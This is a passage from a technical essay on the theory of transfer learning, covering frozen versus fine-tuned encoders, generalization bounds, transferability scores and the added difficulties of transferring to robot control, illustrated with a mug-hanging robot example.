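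Now let $d = 500$, $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\theta = 30$ degrees. With 100 target examples, the frozen encoder has an error of 0.25 and the scratch network 0.81, so pretraining helps a lot. With 1,000 examples, the frozen encoder's error is still 0.25 but the scratch network's has fallen to 0.04, so the same pretrained weights now make the error six times larger. The error curves cross at 580 examples. Without label noise, the frozen encoder starts to hurt once $n/d$ exceeds $\cos^2\theta$, the share of the target that its one feature can express.

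Full fine-tuning also trains $W_1$, starting from the pretrained weights. In this model it keeps the old head, which is possible because both tasks output a single number. Gradient steps change the network only in directions that the target inputs contain. In those directions the fine-tuned network ends up where the scratch network does. In the others, the scratch network's weights are still about 0, while the fine-tuned network's are still $\beta_s$. Guessing $\beta_s$ costs $2 - 2\cos\theta$ for each unit of unseen target, and guessing 0 costs 1, so

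$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{ft}} = \begin{cases}(1-\gamma)(2\cos\theta - 1) & \gamma \le 1 \\ 0 & \gamma > 1\end{cases}$$

Fine-tuning therefore helps when the angle is below 60 degrees, hurts when it is above, and makes no difference once there are more examples than dimensions. The formulas give these errors for $d = 500$ and $\sigma = 0.2$:

| Angle | Target examples | Frozen encoder | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
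|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 100 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| 30° | 400 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 30° | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 75° | 100 | 0.94 | 1.20 | 0.81 |
| 75° | 400 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 75° | 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

At 75 degrees and 100 examples, the fine-tuned network does worse than always answering 0. Limited source data also lowers the 60-degree threshold. With only 600 source examples and the same label noise, fine-tuning starts to hurt at about 53 degrees.

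Tahir and colleagues colour every combination of angle and dataset size by the sign of $\mathcal{T}$, which gives a phase diagram of positive and negative transfer. With a frozen encoder at 45 degrees, transfer hurts between about 274 and 456 examples, helps between 456 and 540, and then hurts again. The strip of positive transfer exists because the scratch network's error spikes when $n$ is close to $d$, where the network overfits the noise. The strip appears even at 90 degrees, where the pretrained feature is useless. In simulations, it vanished once the researchers tuned weight decay for the scratch network, so a poorly tuned baseline can make a useless feature appear to help.

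Simulations of the 500-dimensional network matched the formulas closely. A penalty on the head's weights can't help the frozen encoder, because it only shrinks the one useful feature. More encoders can help, though. In linear regression, *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) found cases where one pretrained model did worse than no transfer but several together did better. Two or three were often much better than one, but going from 10 to 20 added little.

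### How much pretraining should reshape the features

The frozen encoder's error floor of $\sin^2\theta$ comes from an extreme kind of pretraining, called the rich regime, which starts from tiny weights and keeps a single direction. In the opposite extreme, the lazy regime, the features barely move from their random starting values, so the encoder learns almost nothing from pretraining.

Tahir and colleagues looked for a middle ground experimentally, using a two-layer ReLU network (ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0). The target function came from a fixed network of 100 neurons, and the source function came from the same network with 90 of them removed. A fully rich pretrained encoder transferred poorly at nearly every dataset size. Negative transfer disappeared when they penalized the weights for moving away from their starting values and chose the penalty strength that gave the lowest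 error on the target task. The experiment therefore shows that a good penalty strength exists, but not how to find it beforehand.

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, calculate what happens between the extremes. In an infinitely wide network, the random differences between neurons average out, and the features follow deterministic equations. For a linear network with unlimited source data, the trained encoder keeps every direction of the input and stretches $\beta_s$ relative to the rest. Let $\chi$ be the strength of the stretching, which grows with the richness of pretraining. With a frozen encoder, no label noise and fewer than $d$ target examples, their formula can be rearranged as

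$$\mathcal{R} = (1-\gamma)\left[\sin^2\theta + \frac{\cos^2\theta}{(1+\chi\gamma)^2}\right]$$

With $\chi = 0$ this is the error from scratch, $1-\gamma$. Any stretching lowers it, unless the tasks are at right angles. When the tasks are 30 degrees apart, with 400 examples in 500 dimensions, the error is 0.20 from scratch, 0.25 with the one-direction encoder, and 0.05 with $\chi = 9$. With 100 examples, the error is 0.80 from scratch, 0.25 with the one-direction encoder, and 0.28 with $\chi = 9$. An encoder that emphasizes the source task but keeps the other directions therefore does well over a much wider range of dataset sizes.

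Limited source data undermines this, because the encoder also stretches directions that come from sampling error. In the rich extreme, the resulting error is easy to calculate. If the encoder is pretrained on 250 examples in 500 dimensions and then frozen, the error is 0.5 even when the target task is identical to the source task, and no amount of target data lowers it. A network trained from scratch without label noise has lower error after 250 examples. For milder pretraining, the formula contains three constants that Lauditi and colleagues guess from the extreme case instead of calculating, so the theory does not give a real prediction there.

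Their nonlinear theory gives equations that a computer must simulate, but the simulations closely match real training. In one test, a ReLU network with 20,000 neurons learned to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 from 10,000 images, then two other classes from 200 images. Pretraining lowered the test loss for every strength of feature learning they tried on the target task, and the simulated loss curves tracked the real ones.

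The order of the tasks can matter too. After pretraining on a weighted sum of its inputs, a network learned the square of that sum from 100 examples better than a network trained from scratch did. Pretraining on a fifth-degree polynomial didn't help with a second-degree one, although the two depended on similar directions. Lauditi and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to fast-varying features that the simpler task doesn't need.

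### Initial weights and what fine-tuning can reuse

Anguita and colleagues trace the outcome of fine-tuning to the size of each layer's weights at the start of pretraining. In their diagonal linear network, each input number has its own path to the output, along which it is multiplied by a first-layer weight and then by an output weight. (A mirrored pair of weights handles negative values.) The first-layer weights represent the encoder and the output weights represent the head, which the researchers reset before fine-tuning.

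When target data is scarce, many settings of the weights fit it exactly. Anguita and colleagues derive a penalty for every setting and prove that training reaches the exact fit with the lowest total. The penalty for using an input depends on its role in pretraining. Suppose both layers start with equally small weights (an overall scale of 0.001 in their notation). Giving an input a target weight of 0.1 then adds a penalty of 0.0025 if its pretrained weight was 1, and 0.18 if it was unused in pretraining. Fine-tuning is therefore strongly biased toward inputs that mattered for the source task.

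If the overall scale stays the same but the first layer's weights start about 45 times smaller than the head's, the two costs become 0.22 and 0.53, so most of the preference is gone. Pretraining then puts most of its learning into the head, which the user discards. The cost also now grows roughly in proportion to the weight instead of its square, which favours solutions that use only a few inputs.

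| What fine-tuning does | Initial weights that produce it | Best target task |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses source features, hardly refines them | Small, with a larger first layer | Needs the same inputs as the source |
| Reuses and refines | Small, with a somewhat smaller first layer | Needs a few of the source inputs |
| Selects a few inputs, ignoring the source | Small, with a much smaller first layer | Needs different inputs |
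| Neither reuses nor refines | Large, or with a large new head | None of those tried |

Anguita and colleagues prove that no choice of initial weights maximizes both reuse and the preference for few inputs. They calculate the error with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not rigorous in general, but their simulations agreed with the result.

The balance between layers has no effect on the function that pretraining finds. Two networks can thus make identical predictions on the source task and behave differently after fine-tuning. (The theory doesn't cover the similar effect of label smoothing on ImageNet networks.)

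To test the idea on a real architecture, Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random pairs. Shrinking the initial weights of all but the last stage improved accuracy after fine-tuning, although the ranking of the individual scales was not always consistent. Larger weights throughout the network reduced accuracy. A smaller head at the start of fine-tuning helped when the target dataset was of intermediate size. As the theory predicts, the features occupied fewer dimensions after fine-tuning, and nearly all of those dimensions were inherited from pretraining.

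Smaller early layers still helped with a different optimizer, a 60/40 split of the classes and photographs of house numbers. The researchers also pretrained a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) on addition and multiplication modulo 33, 145 and 194, then fine-tuned it on modular arithmetic with old and new moduli. Smaller initial embedding weights generally lowered the error here too. Moduli that shared no prime factor with the old ones were clearly harder.

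These experiments are good support for half of the theory. They don't test the other half, that smaller early layers should hurt when the target needs exactly the source features, because nobody controlled how far the features overlapped. A group that downloads an encoder can't follow the advice, since somebody else chose the initial weights, but it can still choose the scale of its new head or shrink all the pretrained weights by a constant before fine-tuning. Shrinking the weights this way also improved results in the ResNet.

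### Fine-tuning that distorts good features

So far, the target test data has come from the same distribution as the target training data. A robot trained in one kitchen and used in another has a harder problem, because the two distributions differ. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed that fine-tuning can then perform worse than keeping the encoder frozen, even when the pretrained features are excellent.

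One example is a tiny linear network that takes two numbers as input and should output their sum. Its pretrained encoder already computes the ideal feature, which is 0.71 times the sum. In every target training example, the second number is 0. If the encoder is frozen, the head learns to multiply the feature by 1.41, and the network is correct on all inputs.

Fine-tuning starts with a new head at 0 and adjusts the head and the encoder together. It stops when their combined weight on the first number reaches the correct value of 1, with the head at 0.88 and the encoder's first weight at 1.13. The second number is 0 in every training example, so the encoder's second weight gets no gradient and stays at 0.71. The network therefore multiplies the second number by 0.62 when it should multiply it by 1. It makes no error on the training examples or on new inputs of the same kind, but it is wrong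 whenever the second number isn't 0.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are close enough to perfect and the new inputs vary in directions that the training inputs lack, fine-tuning has a higher error on the new inputs than a frozen encoder, even with early stopping. The size of the effect depends on how far the new head starts from the right one, which suggests training the head on the frozen encoder first and fine-tuning everything afterwards. In the example, the head would then start at 1.41, where the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning would change nothing. They prove that this remedy works only for perfect features, in which case a frozen encoder would do just as well.

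They tested all three methods on ten shifts in image data, such as training on satellite photographs from North America and testing on Africa and Europe:

| Method | Accuracy, same kind of data | Accuracy, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Frozen encoder | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The frozen encoder beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, where the theory predicts no advantage because their makers tried to copy the original datasets as closely as possible. Even when the researchers used the shifted data to choose when to stop fine-tuning, it reached only 61.3 percent, against 67.1 percent for the frozen encoder.

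The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. In the linear network, features don't change in directions absent from the training data. In a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on animal photographs, the features of shifted images moved by 0.0167 on average and those of ordinary images by 0.0188, a small difference. Training the head first cut both movements to about 0.001. This remedy works by keeping the features still, but uneven movement may only partly explain why ordinary fine-tuning fails.

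In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) later extended the analysis to classification with language models. They found that training the head first protects the features because the head's predictions are already accurate and its weights have grown. They also applied the analysis to LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices.

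This result differs from that of Anguita and colleagues, who did better with a smaller head, because the two groups were concerned with different inputs. Both find that a small head lets the features change more. Anguita and colleagues tested on the same kind of images they fine-tuned on, where refining the features helps, whereas Kumar and colleagues were concerned with inputs that the target data never covered. A robotics group usually cares about both, and faces the same conflict when training on robot actions damages what a vision-language model learned from images and text in pretraining.

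### From solved models to real networks

Several of the theory's broad predictions hold in ordinary networks. In He, Girshick and Dollár's object detectors, the advantage from pretraining disappeared as the target data grew, which the fine-tuning formula predicts. Yosinski and colleagues found that freezing transferred layers reduced performance more when the tasks were less similar. But many theories would predict these trends, so a stricter test is whether this one can predict the point at which transfer starts to hurt performance.

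Tahir and colleagues tried this with frozen encoders in two-layer ReLU networks. They calculated the share of the target function that the pretrained features can't express, which corresponds to $\sin^2\theta$. They had no theory for the scratch network's error, so they measured it and found that it fell roughly as $n^{-1.18}$. They set the two equal to predict the crossing point, and the prediction matched the experiments better as the number of target examples grew. This worked because they had built the target function themselves and could calculate its overlap with the features, whereas nobody can write down the true function for a robot task like hanging a mug.

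These models can't capture some of what matters in practice. A weighted sum can't express the rule that an arm should close its gripper only if the handle is within reach, because the rule depends on a combination of facts. Adding layers doesn't help a linear network express such rules, which may be why it has no counterpart to general early layers and specialized later ones. A linear network also can't reproduce Yosinski and colleagues' finding that frozen middle layers lose accuracy even when the task is unchanged. An unchanged task corresponds to an angle of 0 degrees, where the frozen encoder's error is only $\sigma^2/(n-2)$. Lauditi and colleagues' polynomials and Anguita and colleagues' modular arithmetic come closer to composition, but they are still much simpler than recognizing a kitchen.

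Both Tahir and colleagues' model and Lauditi and colleagues' linear model assume a single input distribution, as the task-diversity bound does, and also assume that inputs vary equally in every direction. Web photographs and a robot's camera frames satisfy neither assumption. The models also do not cover prompting, which changes no weights.

The source tasks in these models of fine-tuning also have labels. Njaradi and colleagues don't require source labels, but they keep the encoder frozen. Their formula gives zero training error whenever the head has more features than labelled examples, so in that case a perfect fit to 100 demonstrations is no evidence that the encoder suits the task.

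## Why the theory has not caught up

None of these theories lets a robotics group calculate $\mathcal{T}$ for a downloaded encoder and a new task before training anything. Five claims together explain most of the gap: guarantees cover the worst case; nobody can describe real images or text mathematically; the quantities that decide transfer depend on target labels; no representation suits every task; and in vision and language, trying a model has usually been easier than predicting its performance. Each claim faces a serious objection, and the worst-case claim has weakened considerably in recent years. This explanation is an interpretation, because nobody has tested why the theory is missing.

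### Guarantees for cases that never arise

Classical bounds hold for every function a network could compute, including functions that no sensible dataset would produce. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones. Standard image networks still learned every training label, but they did no better than chance on new images. The same networks generalize well when trained on the true labels. A bound that depends only on a network's size and its training error must hold in both cases, so it can't guarantee an error below 90 percent even with the true labels.

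Restricting the bound to the networks that training actually finds can still fail, as Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) showed in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. In one of their examples, the two classes lie on two concentric spheres in many dimensions, and a trained network classifies new points well. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network got nearly all of the moved points wrong, although they look like an ordinary random sample. So for a typical dataset, some trained network classifies new points well but gets nearly all of that dataset wrong. A bound that covers all such networks at once must allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points between the error on the sample and the true error.

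Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, describe the same problem with stability bounds, which depend on how much a model's loss can change when one training example is swapped. Taking the worst case over all datasets and swaps gives a vacuous bound even for small networks. They therefore keep the dataset fixed and use formal verification to compute a region containing all the weights that training could reach with any one example swapped. Another theorem extends the result to other datasets from the same source. Their bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier provable ones and apply to new classification heads on top of large language models.

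That success is part of a wider trend, which is the main objection to blaming worst-case reasoning. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) compares two error bounds for a network with 4.2 million weights that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The classical bound is 946.8 percent and the new one is 8.78 percent, while the measured error is 0.82 percent. Göring and colleagues collected the best published bounds for image networks. The 2022 entries below come from compression bounds by Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, which grow with the number of bits needed to describe the network.

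| Dataset | Year | Network that the bound covers | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2017 | Random noise added to its weights | 2.5% | 17% |
| MNIST | 2021 | Random noise added to its weights | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| MNIST | 2026 | Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2022 | Compressed | – | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2026 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2022 | Compressed | – | 94.6% |
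| CIFAR-100 | 2026 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 44.6% |

Göring and colleagues calculated the 2026 rows themselves. They split the training images into five parts and train a network on four. On the fifth part, they count how often a vote among images with similar features gives the wrong label, and how often that vote disagrees with the network. On separate unlabelled images, they count how often this network disagrees with the full network, which is trained on all five parts. The full network can be wrong only where at least one of these errors or disagreements occurs, so its error is at most the sum of the three rates plus an allowance for sampling. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the rates are 5.7, 1.8 and 1.2 percent, and the allowance raises the limit to 12.4 percent.

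Language models have non-vacuous bounds too. Lotfi and colleagues bound the share of tokens that LLaMA2-7B predicts wrongly at 47.5 percent, while random guessing would be wrong 99.99 percent of the time. For the ten times larger LLaMA2-70B the bound is 58.3 percent, although the larger model fits the text better. Its bound is higher because the compression formula includes a term for the model's size. With two bits per weight and 1.2 trillion tokens of text, that term adds about 6 percentage points for the small model and 20 for the large one.

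That reversal matters for transfer. Lotfi and colleagues argue that their bounds are relevant to later tasks, because an estimate of the quantity they limit had a 97.9 percent correlation with average accuracy on other datasets across GPT-2 models of different sizes. But the limits themselves run the wrong way. They rise from 74.8 percent for the smallest GPT-2 to 79.2 and 89.5 percent for two larger ones, while accuracy on other tasks improves with size. Anyone who chose among these models by their guarantees would pick the weakest. (In their 2023 paper, Lotfi and colleagues had found that bounds improved with size, but for models that they compressed heavily during training.)

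Guarantees for large networks can now be informative, but the tight ones rely on large datasets, because compression bounds need an enormous amount of data for each bit of the model. Suppose the mug-hanging group accepts a bound 25 percentage points above its training error, with a 5 percent chance that the bound fails. By the formula in the first section, 100 demonstrations then let it choose among about 13,000 policies fixed in advance. Fine-tuning chooses among vastly more, even if only the changes to the pretrained weights are described.

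Göring and colleagues' bounds need held-out labelled images, so they can't predict a model's error on a new dataset before some of that dataset is labelled. With the same frozen DINOv2 encoder, error rises from 20.9 percent on ImageNet to 37.5 percent on ImageNetV2, a newer test set built to resemble the original. Their method gives a valid upper bound of 43 percent on ImageNetV2, but it uses labelled ImageNetV2 images to do so.

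Göring and colleagues found that good generalization in their experiments depended on images of one class having similar features, a structure that worst-case analysis leaves out. They trained networks on photographs of house numbers with a penalty that pushed apart the features of images with the same label. Training accuracy stayed near 100 percent, while accuracy on new images fell toward 10 percent, which is chance. They do not explain why ordinary training produces similar features within a class.

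### Nobody can describe the data

A theory of why networks succeed has to include something about the data. Simon and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which rules out any single learning method that generalizes on arbitrary data. Researchers can inspect every training image, but the distribution of the data has "defied simple characterization". Nobody can write a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixel values. Simon and colleagues remark that people invented deep learning because such formulas are so hard to write.

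Some regularities in images and text are well known. Detail in natural images gets weaker at finer scales according to a power law, and word frequencies in nearly all languages also follow a power law. Images and text both have parts made of smaller parts. But web photographs and frames from a workbench camera share the image properties, so the mug group can't use them to choose a source task. Theorists instead assume simpler data, such as inputs that vary equally in every direction, hidden classes, or text generated by a hidden Markov model. These assumptions make theorems possible, but users have to guess how far real data departs from them.

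A theory may not need such a description to be useful. One of the most useful results in deep learning theory is μP, a rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates as a network gets wider. It lets engineers find a good learning rate on a small model and use it for a much larger one. The rule includes no description of the text that the model learns from.

There is also evidence that a model's details matter less than one might think. Simon and colleagues point to two quite different image generators that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Other studies found that the features of language models and image models grow more alike as the models improve. If all good encoders are converging on the same features, a theory might predict transfer from the encoder's quality alone.

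These are good reasons to expect some kind of theory, but they help less with transfer. μP works because the data stay the same as the network grows, whereas a theory of transfer has to account for the relation between two datasets. Simon and colleagues note that convergence depends strongly on how one measures similarity between features, and that nobody knows how far it extends. Two encoders can also be alike in most respects but differ in the one that matters for controlling a gripper.

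### The deciding quantities depend on target labels

Predicting transfer in general requires some information about the labels, because a measure that uses only the encoder and the unlabelled data has the same value for every task on that data. For example, two tasks might use the same photographs of mugs, one naming each mug's colour and the other reporting which way its handle points. An encoder trained on web categories may suit one task and not the other, but the measure would be the same for both.

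Tripuraneni and colleagues define task diversity using the true encoder and heads, which nobody knows. The joint error and the angle $\theta$ in the solvable linear model both depend on the target task's correct answers. Tahir and colleagues add that it remains hard even to identify unambiguously which features a deep network has learned.

However, most groups have some target labels. The mug group could use its 100 demonstrations to estimate how well each encoder suits the task without fine-tuning any of them. Transferability scores are attempts to make this estimate.

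### Transferability scores and scaling laws

*Topology-Driven Transferability Estimation for 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) sets out the formulas of the two best-known scores while adapting them to medical scans. LEEP needs a pretrained classifier. Let $\theta(x)_z$ be the probability that the classifier assigns to source category $z$ for image $x$. From the $n$ labelled target images, one calculates $\hat P(y \mid z)$, which is how often target label $y$ goes with source category $z$, weighting each image by the classifier's probabilities. The score is the average log-probability that this rule gives to the correct labels:

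$$\text{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(\sum_{z}\hat P(y_i \mid z)\,\theta(x_i)_z\Big)$$

Suppose the target images are two mugs and two kettles, and the source categories are "cup" and "pot". The classifier gives each mug a 0.9 chance of being a cup and each kettle a 0.9 chance of being a pot. If the target labels are "mug" and "kettle", the rule gives each correct label a probability of 0.82, and LEEP is −0.20. If the labels are "handle left" and "handle right", and one mug and one kettle have each label, every probability is 0.5 and LEEP is −0.69, the same as guessing.

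LEEP doesn't apply to an encoder like DINOv3, which has no source categories, or to a target whose answers are movements. LogME uses the features instead. With $F$ the features of $N$ target examples and $y_c$ a list marking which of them belong to class $c$, out of $C$ classes, the score is

$$\text{LogME} = \frac{1}{CN}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p(y_c \mid F)$$

Here $p(y_c \mid F)$ is the probability of the labels averaged over all linear heads, with large weights treated as less likely. We average because, with 384 features and 100 examples, the best head would fit almost any labels perfectly, so we could not judge the features by its fit. The average is high only if many plausible heads give the right answers.

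These scores have a poor record. On the standard benchmark, a fixed ranking of models that ignored the data beat even LogME, the best of them. Singh and colleagues traced this to the benchmark's models, most of which are larger and smaller versions of two designs. The largest usually performs best, and ResNet-152 came first on 8 of 10 datasets. When they removed the larger versions, leaving 7 of the 11 networks, every score fell below 0.6 on all but two datasets. One variant of LEEP ranged from 0.84 on pet photographs to −0.51 on aircraft, where it ranked the better networks lower.

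In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) compared 12 candidate networks for each of eight medical target tasks. All were ResNet-18s pretrained on different datasets, so the candidates did not differ in size. They calculated seven transferability scores on random subsets containing 5 to 75 percent of the target data. Small changes in the subset changed the rankings, which overall agreed poorly with the order of the networks after fine-tuning. That order also changed when they judged the networks by AUC instead of accuracy.

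Their smallest subset holds about 27 breast ultrasound images. The mug group's data is similarly scarce, and some scores break down with so few examples. The H-score, for example, estimates how every pair of features varies together, and that estimate is unreliable when there are far more features than examples.

LogME has done well in at least one realistic test. *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) used it to rank encoders for recognizing the current stage of an operation from video. Its rank correlation with accuracy after fine-tuning was about 0.83 on two datasets. But combining the scores by their maximum instead of their minimum or mean lowered the correlation to 0.70–0.75, and another score, TransRate, ranked stronger models lower. Claßen and colleagues cite an earlier study of 715,000 experimental variations in which the best score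 depended on small details of the set-up. A group can't tell in advance which score to trust, and checking would take the fine-tuning runs the score was meant to avoid.

Scaling laws for transfer come closer than the scores to measuring the benefit of pretraining, because they include a comparison with training from scratch. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) pretrained language models on ordinary text and fine-tuned them on Python code. They also trained models of the same size from scratch, and calculated how much more code those would have needed to reach the same loss. When code was scarce, this amount followed a power law in model size and the amount of fine-tuning data, so small runs can predict larger ones.

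The exponents, however, come from fitting a curve to many finished runs, and each new pair of source and target needs a new fit. Simon and colleagues say that no framework can yet predict the exponents of even ordinary scaling laws from first principles across realistic settings. A group with 100 demonstrations would also have very few points to fit.

### A representation is good only for some tasks

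Even a perfect measurement of an encoder would leave out the tasks that somebody wants to use it for. The coarsest grouping that Meng and colleagues define for a family of future tasks makes this exact. If each task is a function $h$ from inputs to correct answers, the rule for putting two inputs in the same group is

$$x \sim x' \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad h(x) = h(x') \ \text{ for every task } h \text{ in the family}$$

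If the only task is to name a mug's colour, and mugs are red or blue, mugs fall into two groups. Adding the task of reporting whether the handle points left or right makes four. An encoder that gives red mugs the same features whichever way the handle points merges two of the four groups. If left and right are equally common among red mugs, any head on that encoder gets their handle direction wrong at least half the time, however many labels it is trained on.

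Source accuracy doesn't show whether such a merger has happened. The two CIFAR-100 networks in each pair were nearly equal on the source task, but the one trained with an extra objective to keep chosen distinctions did much better on new tasks with few labels. Another experiment increased the number of distinctions the objective covered, in five steps from none to all. Average accuracy on new tasks rose at every step, from 0.267 to 0.321 for a ResNet-18 and from 0.281 to 0.326 for a DenseNet-121.

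An encoder that is better for one family of tasks can be worse for another. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, encoders trained with and without the extra objective all reached 100 percent accuracy on the source task. Over 1,004 new tasks with few labels, those trained with it averaged 0.604 and those trained without it averaged 0.641. The encoders trained without it did better for all five random seeds, but the gap almost vanished with full target data.

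An encoder that keeps more information can make a task harder. Recent general-purpose encoders do seem to work by keeping everything, since a frozen DINOv3 does well on a broad range of tasks, but Meng and colleagues give an example in which this hurts. Suppose the correct answer is yes when exactly one of two facts holds, and all four combinations are equally common. If an encoder has one feature for each fact, the best linear head on it is wrong a quarter of the time, because no straight line separates the yes cases from the no cases. If the encoder instead records only whether the two facts differ, a linear head can be perfect, even though the facts themselves are lost.

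Features can also contain information in a form that no single head can use. Meng and colleagues applied a reversible scrambling to the features of a frozen encoder. Accuracy on new tasks with few labels stayed at 0.41 when every image got the same scrambling, but fell to 0.015 when each image got its own. Anyone who knew the scrambling for each image could still undo it and recover 0.41.

A better reply is that people don't need encoders for every conceivable task, only for recognizing, locating and handling ordinary objects, and a large enough encoder might cover those tasks. I think this reply mostly succeeds.

 

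The lack of a universal representation doesn't rule out prediction, but any prediction has to start from a particular task or family of tasks. The mug group can describe its task in words but can't write down the function $h$ from camera frames to movements, so it again faces the difficulty of describing real data.

### Trying a model is cheap, except on hardware

In vision and language, people rarely need to predict which network will work best, because they can measure it. A theory would have to be very accurate to be worth using instead. Singh and colleagues' benchmark fine-tunes each of its 11 networks with four learning rates and five strengths of weight decay, so finding the best network for a dataset takes 220 training runs. Claßen and colleagues gave every pairing of encoder and target 50 tuning trials, or 4,800 trials across the eight targets. They did this twice, once for accuracy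 and once for AUC, on seven GPUs.

Easy experiments should also help theorists, and Simon and colleagues list them among the field's main advantages. A researcher can test a conjecture within days and record every weight and gradient along the way. The ease of experimenting therefore can't explain why theorists have failed to find a theory, but it can explain why practitioners have put little pressure on them to find a predictive one, and why a field can prosper while using little theory in its daily work.

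The history of μP fits this account. Tuning the learning rate of a very large model by trial and error is too expensive, and practitioners did adopt a theoretical rule for setting it. This is only weak support, because it is a single example and μP addresses an easier problem than transfer.

Testing every candidate instead of predicting the best one is much harder in robotics. The same grid of 220 runs would give the mug group 220 policies to try on a real arm, many times each. Prediction would therefore be most useful in robotics, but the field also has far fewer finished comparisons to base predictions on.

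### Would AI-written proofs close the gap?

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If the missing part of the theory of transfer is a proof, it is reasonable to expect these systems to supply it soon.

The evidence so far suggests that the theory lacks good definitions more than it lacks proofs. The task-diversity bound already has a complete proof, but even a sharper version would contain $\nu$, which nobody can evaluate for transfer from web photographs to a robot arm. *When More Data Doesn't Help* proved that learning which sources are relevant is impossible in general without further assumptions. A stronger prover can't get around that result, so somebody has to find an extra assumption that is both true of real tasks and possible to check.

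Simon and colleagues' list of ten open directions also suggests that the bottleneck is a lack of definitions. Among other things, they ask for a formal definition of a feature, a mathematical account of natural data, the right notion of a function's complexity, and the right way to compare two networks' features. None of the ten is a precise conjecture that only lacks a proof. No study has established that definitions are the bottleneck, which is an inference from these cases.

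Simon and colleagues instead expect breakthroughs to come from human scientists working with AI, and they argue that people will need a theory they can read in order to oversee AI systems. Their forecast dates from April 2026 and may not last, but the need for a readable theory doesn't depend on it.

AI systems could also search for definitions. A good definition would be a number calculated from an encoder and a small set of target examples that predicts $\mathcal{T}$ for pairs of tasks not used to choose it. In vision, an automated system could fine-tune and train from scratch on thousands of pairs, propose candidates, and discard those that predict $\mathcal{T}$ badly. The five claims don't rule this out, and the low cost of trials would make it easier. A definition found this way might still fail for robot arms, where checking it takes physical trials.

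## Why robot control is a harder case

Apart from the expense of hardware trials, robot control is harder for transfer theory than image classification because more can differ between source and target, and because a policy's mistakes change its later inputs. If an arm moves to the wrong place, the policy's next input shows a different scene, whereas mislabeling one photograph has no effect on the next.

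At each time step $t$, the robot is in a state $x_t$, which includes the positions of the gripper and the mug. The policy $\pi$ picks an action $u_t = \pi(x_t)$, such as moving 2 mm left. The physics of the robot and the scene, called the dynamics, then produces the next state, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$. A rollout is one attempt at the task, lasting $H$ steps. Real policies usually take camera images as input, but most of the theory assumes they take the state itself.

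Behaviour cloning treats learning from demonstrations as supervised learning, with the demonstrated states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, names covariate shift as one of the main obstacles to trusting policies trained this way. Covariate shift means that the states a policy reaches when it runs differ from those in the demonstrations.

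### Robot, environment and task

*Transfer Learning in Robotics* (Jaquier, Welle and colleagues, 2023) describes a source or a target by its robot, environment and task. The robot is a body with a particular shape, way of moving and set of sensors. The environment is the physical or simulated world around it, and the task is the goal it must reach there. Transfer learning reuses experience when at least one of the three has changed.

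Jaquier and colleagues use the running example of a pair of fixed arms that place a box on a conveyor belt. If a humanoid takes over the job, only the robot changes. If the humanoid has to hand the box to somebody instead, the task changes too. If it has to do this in space, the environment also changes, because the box no longer has weight. Moving a policy from a simulator to a real arm changes only the environment. When they wrote, Jaquier and colleagues considered transfer across two changes at once largely unexplored in robotics. They also expect that experience with the box would not help a humanoid learn to kick a ball, and might hurt, though this is an untested illustration.

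Whether a robot can reuse a motion depends on how the motion is described. If a robot with longer arms copies the joint angles of one with shorter arms, its hand ends up somewhere else. Copying the path of the hand fixes this but fails if an obstacle is in the way, and then the robot has to know the goal of the motion.

The mug-hanging group's encoder does not quite fit this scheme. Jaquier and colleagues allow a human to stand in for the source robot, for example by demonstrating a task, but a collection of web photographs contains no body and no actions. The encoder may have learned what mugs look like, but it was never trained to predict what happens when a mug is pushed.

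### How a one-centimetre error grows

Suppose the group's 100 demonstrations all follow nearly the same path to the mug. Early in a rollout, the policy makes a small error that leaves the gripper 1 cm to the left of that path. The next camera frame shows the mug in a part of the image where no demonstration had it at this stage. The training loss did not include such a frame, so nothing ensures that the policy steers back.

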